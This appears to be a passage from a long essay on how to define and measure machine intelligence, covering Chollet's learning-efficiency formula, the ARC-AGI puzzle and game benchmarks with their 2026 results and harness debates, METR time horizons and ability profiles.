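For each task T, θ<sub>T</sub> is the level of skill that counts as good enough and ω<sub>T</sub> is the value of reaching it. A curriculum C is the sequence of situations, responses and feedback in training, and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only curricula that bring the system to the required skill, so a system that often fails to learn gets a lower score.

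The other three terms compare programs by length. Let S be the shortest program that does the task well enough, and let H(S) be its length, which is again Kolmogorov complexity. H(S | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces S with x as its input, or roughly how much of S is missing from x. If M<sub>0</sub> is the system before training, its priors are the share of the solution it already contains:

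$$P = \frac{H(S) - H(S \mid M_0)}{H(S)}$$

If S is 1,000 bits long and the system needs 900 bits beyond what it already knows to produce it, P is 0.1. Irrelevant knowledge adds little to P, so knowing every capital city barely lowers a system's score when the task is a maze.

Experience adds up what each step of training could have taught the system, where M<sub>t</sub> is the system at step t and D<sub>t</sub> the data it receives:

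$$E = \frac{1}{H(S)} \sum_t \big[\, H(S \mid M_t) - H(S \mid M_t, D_t) \,\big]$$

Noise adds nothing to this sum, and repetition adds to it only if the system has not yet learned the material. If a fast learner needs 10 steps and a slow one needs 100, the formula counts 10 steps for the first and all 100 for the second.

Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that is still missing after combining the initial system with R, the shortest program that would have performed perfectly in training:

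$$GD = \frac{H(S \mid R, M_0)}{H(S)}$$

Suppose a system has to label points on a line and learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". Suppose the simplest program that fits both examples is "true if above zero". If the test includes −0.1 and the right label is "true", that program fails, and the system needs something the program did not contain. When the simplest program that fits the training examples also passes the test, generalization difficulty (GD) is zero, and the system gets no credit for learning the task.

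Chollet disagrees with Legg and Hutter about the scope of intelligence. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb, but nobody is fit for life on the surface of Venus. Human thinking is specialised too, since people easily find short routes through a few points on a map but do badly when asked for the longest route. He therefore wants to test machines on tasks that matter to people, using only the core knowledge that Spelke thinks infants start with, as his ARC puzzles do.

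Like Legg and Hutter, he assumes that the system has been given its goal. His paper does not model why a system would pursue skill at a task, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition applies whether or not a system can set its own goals.

### Ten trials against 10,000

Two systems, Quick and Slow, reach the same skill at a task, Quick after 10 trials and Slow after 10,000. Suppose ω and θ are 1 and the curriculum is certain, so the score is GD/(P + E), and GD is 0.5 for both systems. The solution is 1,000 bits long, both systems start with 100 bits of it, and each trial offers 50 bits of relevant information that is new to the system. Quick's experience is 10 × 50/1,000 = 0.5, and Slow's is 500.

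We then learn that Quick had practised similar tasks and already had 900 of the 1,000 bits. The table shows two cases. In one, the 10 trials supply half of the missing 100 bits and Quick has to work out the rest. In the other, the trials supply all 100.

| System | P | E | GD | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.1 | 500 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Quick, as it first appeared | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
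| Quick, after practice on similar tasks | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Quick, after practice on nearly identical tasks | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The ratio of Quick's score to Slow's falls from more than 800 to about 50, and in the last case Slow scores higher. Practice lowers Quick's score in two ways, by raising P and by lowering GD.

Counting every trial, including earlier practice, would give a different answer. If Quick had practised 50,000 times, it would have needed 50,010 trials to Slow's 10,000, and Slow would win in either version. But Quick may be able to use that practice on a hundred other tasks, so counting all of it towards this one seems unfair. Chollet avoids this problem by starting each system afresh on every task, so earlier practice counts as part of its priors, though he says the definition could be extended to lifelong learning.

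For a language model, pretraining is the earlier practice. Developers rarely publish all of the pretraining data, so an outsider who sees a model learn a task from ten examples usually cannot tell which of Quick's three rows applies.

### Objections to measuring efficiency

Nobody can calculate Chollet's score exactly, for the same reason that nobody can calculate K. Chollet concedes that fully quantifying prior knowledge would be impractical and recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. This is sensible for two learning programs but rules out the comparison that interests most people, between a person and a model trained on much of the web. The definition has been more useful as a guide to designing tests than as a formula.

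*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) adds that measuring intelligence by learning efficiency assumes a constant learning rate. One learner might reach 50% accuracy after 10 trials and 60% after 1,000, while another reaches 40% and 90% after the same numbers of trials. Chollet's fixed skill threshold makes such learners comparable, but the result depends on the threshold. The first learner is more efficient if the threshold is 50%, but only the second reaches 80%.

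A more basic objection is that users want skill and don't care where it came from. A hospital that buys a program to read X-rays needs to know how many tumours it misses, not how many images it learned from. Legg and Hutter make a similar point about computing resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, we would not call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller. But they do think speed of learning matters, and they describe a fast learner as "data efficient". *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) goes further and counts a model as intelligent within a domain if it reliably gives correct answers there, even if the model is frozen and can't learn anything. It treats the rate of learning as a separate dimension.

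Chollet replies that a finished program is no more intelligent than the paper on which somebody writes a proof, because the intelligence lies in the process that produced the program. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defends the same distinction, defining a skill as the ability to achieve a specific goal under known conditions. The distinction works well for Deep Blue but less well for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was not in any training data and is therefore evidence of generalisation, however much Claude had read.

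Chollet's ratio hides this distinction. A system with a generalization difficulty (GD) of 0.8 and a total of 8 for priors and experience scores 0.1, and so does one with a GD of 0.05 and a total of 0.5. The first needed a lot of priors and experience to solve a task very different from its training, while the second needed little to solve a task close to its training. An employer whose staff face new problems every week might well prefer the first. It therefore seems better to report separate figures for skill, novelty, and priors and experience than to argue over which of them to call "intelligence".

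### Measuring beyond the human range

Comparing machines with people raises the question of which people. On a test of PhD-level science questions, experts in the field average about 70%, whereas most people would have to guess. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose using the whole world's population as the reference. They rate what each question demands on 18 scales, such as reasoning and knowledge, and estimate the share p of all people who would answer it correctly. Its level is

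$$L = -\log_B p$$

With a base B of 10, a question that one person in 100 can answer is at level 2, and one that one in 1,000 can answer is at level 3. If half of a group of graduate students can answer the level 3 question, a study that treated them as typical would put it at level 0.3. The method shows clearly how much the sample matters, but the world figures are estimates that a language model extrapolates from school and reasoning tests. The team could check the extrapolation only against groups for which they had data.

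Such a scale also has an upper limit. About 8 billion people are alive, so a question that exactly one of them can answer is at level 9.9, and a question that nobody can answer has no level. Comparison with people is a poor way to measure abilities that they lack, such as holding a million tokens of text in view at once.

José Hernández-Orallo, a co-author of the study, has worked since the 1990s on tests that could apply to any kind of mind. His original C-test, from 1998, used letter sequences such as a, d, g, j, which continues with m, and measured each one's difficulty by the length and running time of the shortest program that generates it. The test left out ambiguous sequences such as a, b, b, c, c, which could continue with c if each letter appears once more than the last, or with d if every letter after a appears twice.

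Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, replaces the simple computer behind that test with a language model. One sequence begins Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro, and the rule is "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". The difficulty of continuing a sequence x with y is

$$Kt(y \mid x) = \min_p \big[\, c(p \mid x) + \log_2 \tau(p \mid x) \,\big]$$

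where p is a hint that leads the reference model to the right continuation, c is the hint's cost in bits, which is higher the less likely the model considers those words, and τ is the number of tokens the model processes. A hint with a probability of 1 in 2³⁰ costs 30 bits. If the model then needs 1,024 tokens, that adds 10, for a difficulty of 40. Each further bit doubles the work of searching for the answer.

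Checking a hint is much easier than finding one, so a small model can certify questions that no current model can answer. In a trial with twelve models, the models succeeded less often on harder questions (correlation −0.79), and their scores agreed fairly well with an independent index of ability (0.76). The hardest certified questions were about 190 bits above the strongest model's level. Twelve models are a small sample, and the difficulties of the hardest questions are upper bounds, since someone may find a better hint that lowers them.

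The new test has no human ceiling, but it is still tied to people because the reference model learned from their writing. A sequence based on European geography is easy for that model, while one based on whale song might look like noise. A different reference model would assign different difficulties, much as a different reference machine changes universal intelligence scores. Legg and Hutter's criticism of the original C-test also still applies, because the test-taker only observes a pattern and predicts how it continues, and cannot act to find out more.

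## Tests that measure learning: the ARC-AGI series and its results

A test based on Chollet's definition of intelligence needs tasks that are new to everyone and require little prior knowledge, and the testers should be able to measure how much experience each test-taker uses. Chollet and the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit he co-founded, have tried to meet these conditions with the ARC-AGI series. The first two tests consist of puzzles with a fixed set of examples. The third, from March 2026, consists of games in which players have to find out everything by acting. At first, members of the public could play them but the best AI models could not. Six months later, a model was playing them in fewer moves than the typical person who finished them.

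### Grid puzzles

Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, and one hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. The solver works out the rule from the pairs and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, and Chollet intended the rules to require only core knowledge, such as what an object is or whether one thing is inside another.

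According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), people need about 30 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. The best program in a 2020 contest with 913 teams searched through combinations of hand-written operations and solved only about 20% of the puzzles. Making language models larger helped little. Progress came from systems that do more computation on each new puzzle. Some adjust their weights using the puzzle's examples, a method that reached 53.5% on the private puzzles in 2024. Others, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, reason at length before answering. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that combine several steps and take people about 300 seconds.

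Machines have now largely solved the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles too. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winners of the 2025 contest scored 24.03% on the private puzzles. A year later Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, according to EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, adds that three other teams passed 85%, and that a model with just 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on a separate leaderboard. The average human test-taker scores 60% on these puzzles, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*.

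High scores may be due in large part to practice. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the solutions with a program, then train it on the correct ones, repeating this millions of times. The Foundation believes that something like this has happened with the leading models, on purpose or by accident. As evidence, it reports that it gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of digits without naming the test or explaining which colours the digits stood for. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, as in the ARC colour code. This strongly suggests that the model had seen ARC data, but it doesn't show how much that helped. In Chollet's terms, that exposure would count as a prior, like Quick's earlier practice.

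### Games without instructions

An ARC-AGI-3 game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 squares, in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning, and models get only a short prompt that begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The game waits for each move, so reflexes don't matter. The first level is easy and introduces the controls. Later levels combine what the player has learned.

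The designers left out numbers, letters, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". In the undisguised version of Dubey and colleagues' game, people could guess that a key opens a door. In ARC-AGI, they have to rely on more basic knowledge of objects, gravity and things that seem to act on purpose.

The games also have to differ from one another, and the designers check this by comparing the lengths of the programs that solve them, much as Chollet's formula does. If two games each take a 1,000-line program to solve, but a single 1,000-line program can solve both, the games are probably too alike. The designers also check that a program pressing keys at random for a million steps can't beat any level after the first.

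The 135 games form three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public ones. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 semi-private games, which could leak because they are sent to the developers' servers. It keeps the other 55 fully private for its yearly contest. Scores on the public games are not comparable with scores on the other sets, because the public games are easier and developers can practise on them or build software around them. ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human solutions. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that gets almost the same score by having a model write each game's rules as a program.

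To find out what people can do, the Foundation invited 486 members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco and tried out 414 candidate games on them. Each person played about nine games in 90 minutes, with one attempt at each. The Foundation paid each person $115 to $140, plus $5 for every game solved. About ten people tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level.

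This is why the Foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games. The claim is true of people as a group, partly because the designers revised or dropped the games that people could not solve. Individuals do much worse. Testers finished 145 of 342 attempts at the public games, or 42%, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

### How the score counts actions

The score depends on the total number of actions a player takes on a level, whether to explore or to carry out a plan. If h is the human baseline for the level and the model takes a actions, its score is

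$$S = \left[\min\left(1.15,\; \frac{h}{a}\right)\right]^2$$

Suppose the baseline is 30 actions. A model that takes 40 gets (30/40)² = 56%, and one that takes 60 gets 25%. The testers stop the model after 150 actions, five times the baseline, so the lowest score for a completed level is 4%. Reasoning is free, because only moves in the game count. The cap of 1.15 prevents one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. (As printed, the formula squares the cap and allows 132%, whereas the paper's text gives the maximum as 115%.)

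Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. A model that matches the baseline on the first four levels and takes 40 actions on the fifth, where the baseline is 30, scores (10 + 5 × 0.5625)/15, or 85%. If it never finishes the fifth level, it gets at most 67%. The final score is the average over all the games.

At launch, the baseline h was the number of actions the second-best player took. In April 2026, ARC Prize changed it to the median number of actions among people who completed the level, because one lucky run could set a standard that skill alone could not reach. The change raised scores by only about half a point, but 100% now represents a typical successful player instead of one of the best. Most people still score below that, because the median excludes those who gave up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our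 scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

### From under 1% to 100%

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of any leading model on the semi-private games, 0.5%. A model could earn that score by completing only the first level of a handful of the 55 games at human speed. Two later models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, also scored below 1%. ARC Prize examined 160 of their runs and found three recurring errors, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

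Scores then rose quickly, as the table shows. They depend on the harness, the software around a model during a test that controls what information the model receives and keeps and what actions it can take. ARC Prize has a standard harness, which is the same for every model, and a provider adapter, which uses the memory features that each developer has built for its model.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
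|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December figures come from Faisal's account of the results the Foundation released on December 4. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) had already reported in mid-November that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach a perfect score.

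The yearly contest has different rules, which require entrants to publish their solutions and run their programs offline. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 part with a score of 72.56%. ARC Prize reported that the same team had led at mid-year with a small open language model that plays by writing and running Python programs. The $700,000 grand prize is still unclaimed.

### Why memory settings changed the scores

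OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly at simple games. Its researchers found that the standard harness kept the model's past moves and some brief notes but discarded its private reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game again each time.

The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. One picture of the grid takes at least 4,096 characters, one for each square, so the record could hold at most 42 pictures. People take about 50 actions to finish one level of a public game, so by the end of a level that long, the model no longer had access to the first pictures.

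OpenAI switched on two settings that its own products use. One keeps the private reasoning, and the other, compaction, summarises old material. With both on, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and used about a sixth as many output tokens.

OpenAI has an interest in this result, but ARC Prize then tested Astra on the semi-private games and also found a large effect. With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting. Its best run with the adapter cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for the best run without it. Even with reasoning set to "none", the adapter raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. That setting should leave little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain probably came from better handling of the game's history.

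### A hidden ability or a different system?

One reading of these results is that the models already had an ability they could not show in the standard harness. Another is that the adapter tests a different system, which combines a model with its developer's memory software.

ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it gives the model all the information needed to solve each game and lets the model decide what to write down. Deciding what to remember is part of learning, and ARC Prize believes that a future general intelligence should be able to succeed under these conditions. A common interface also allows a fair comparison between companies, whereas each adapter is different and carries forward reasoning that outsiders can't read. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning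 than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning.

On the other hand, the human testers could remember their thoughts between moves. A person who forgot them would be like Henry Molaison, reading notes on a game she did not remember playing, and her score would be a poor measure of how well she learns. OpenAI also trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning, so the standard harness tests them under conditions they were not trained for.

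The Foundation's main objection to special harnesses, that they can contain human knowledge of the games, does not apply to the adapter either. The Foundation had good reason to worry, because in its early tests a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game but left it at 0% on another. But compaction and retained reasoning contain no hints about any game, and OpenAI's customers use both for ordinary work.

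The adapter therefore gives the fairer comparison with people, who keep their memories, while the standard harness is better for comparing models with each other. Constantin's headline overstates the harness's effect. She explains that many people mixed the two harnesses by comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. But with the standard harness for both, the score still rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in less than two months. Claude Fable 5.2 has since reached 81.2% with that harness, so a high score no longer requires the adapter.

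### Fewer actions than people

With the adapter and maximum reasoning, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to keep using actions more efficiently than AI, because a machine that managed to finish a game would still need far more exploration. This is true of systems that search more or less blindly, such as the two best entries in a 2025 preview contest, which tried as many actions as they could to find a winning combination. Language models, however, tend to fail at a game until they have worked out its rules, and then play about as efficiently as people.

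Astra's notes give some idea of how it does this. It invented a shorthand for each game. For example, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" stood for a sequence of changes to coloured parts. Like EMPA, it used a compact model of the game to plan its moves, but nobody had given it the notation or a list of the objects. In a separate test where it could run code, Astra wrote solvers for individual games and checked their predictions against what happened.

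The result is strong evidence against the claim that machines always need much more trial and error than people to learn something new. It does not settle which of them learns more efficiently in Chollet's sense, because the count begins with the first move of the game, and Astra had already been through pretraining and reinforcement learning on a huge scale. Excluding letters and keys from the games removes some of this advantage, but a model that has solved thousands of other puzzles and written many programs still has useful habits. A developer could also have trained its model on similar games, which outsiders can't easily check. The human players had years of experience too, and nobody measured how many of them often play puzzle games.

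Counting only actions also ignores the cost of thinking. The run in which Astra beat the median on 96% of levels cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus the bonuses. Most of that fee was for their time, and the Foundation estimates that the energy a brain uses on one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. AI prices tend to fall, so this objection may weaken soon.

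In these games, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and every level has a fixed goal. The Foundation lists "goal-setting" among the abilities it tests, because players have to work out what the goal is. But the designers chose that goal, so the games don't test whether players can set their own, as a child does when inventing a new use for clothespins.

OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called the model artificial general intelligence. ARC Prize does not make that claim, and it had said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model impressive but thinks the key question is how robustly it can build models of the world. He expects it to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the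 real world. Marcus, the psychologist who wrote about negative evidence in 1993, has long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models, and he takes Astra's notes as support for this view.

ARC-AGI-4, which the Foundation hopes to launch in the first quarter of 2027, is supposed to test invention. According to Faisal, its tasks will require new ideas, not just the use of known ones. They will be difficult to score, because a program can easily detect that a player has won a game but can't recognise a good idea that nobody has had before. The designers could list the ideas they will accept, but that would make the test closed again. They could use human judges instead, but then the results would depend on the judges' taste.

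### Time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete. Its staff time skilled people on a collection of tasks, most of them in software, and fit a curve to the model's successes and failures on the same tasks:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, and β sets how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. With a horizon of one hour and a β of 1, a model would complete 80% of tasks that take people 15 minutes and 20% of tasks that take them four hours.

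In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, up from about one hour in March 2025. It estimated that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, which would multiply it by ten in a year.

A time horizon measures a model's skill, regardless of how the model acquired it. The 27 hours are a person's working time, not the model's, and they do not depend on how much training the model needed. If developers train a model on thousands of similar tasks, its horizon may grow without any improvement in its ability to learn. Still, long tasks usually require some learning, because working on an unfamiliar program for 27 hours involves finding out how it works.

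The human times also depend on what people already know. In its original 2025 study, METR found that contractors who were new to a software project took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained it. If the same ratio held for longer tasks, work that takes a newcomer 27 hours would take a maintainer about 1.5 to 5.5 hours. A model with a horizon of 27 hours might therefore match a new contractor but be much less useful to someone who knows the project well.

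### Ability profiles

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, takes a third approach and scores ten areas of cognition, each worth ten points. GPT-4 got 27 out of 100, with none for reasoning about new problems. GPT-5 got 57, including 7 for reasoning and full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing. Both got zero for storing long-term memories.

These scores are out of date because the latest model they cover is GPT-5, released in August 2025. Judging by the ARC results, a current model would almost certainly score higher on reasoning. Its mathematics score could not rise, because GPT-5 already had all ten points, and the scale does not distinguish an educated adult from a system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis.

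The zero for memory is harder to update. Current systems keep notes and summaries, but Hendrycks and colleagues regard long inputs and searchable records as workarounds that can make a model look more generally capable than it is. OpenAI concludes nearly the opposite from ARC-AGI-3, that removing such aids made its model look less capable than it was. The two positions are compatible if they concern different periods of time, since compaction can be enough for a game that lasts a few hundred moves, while learning a job over several months requires much more memory.
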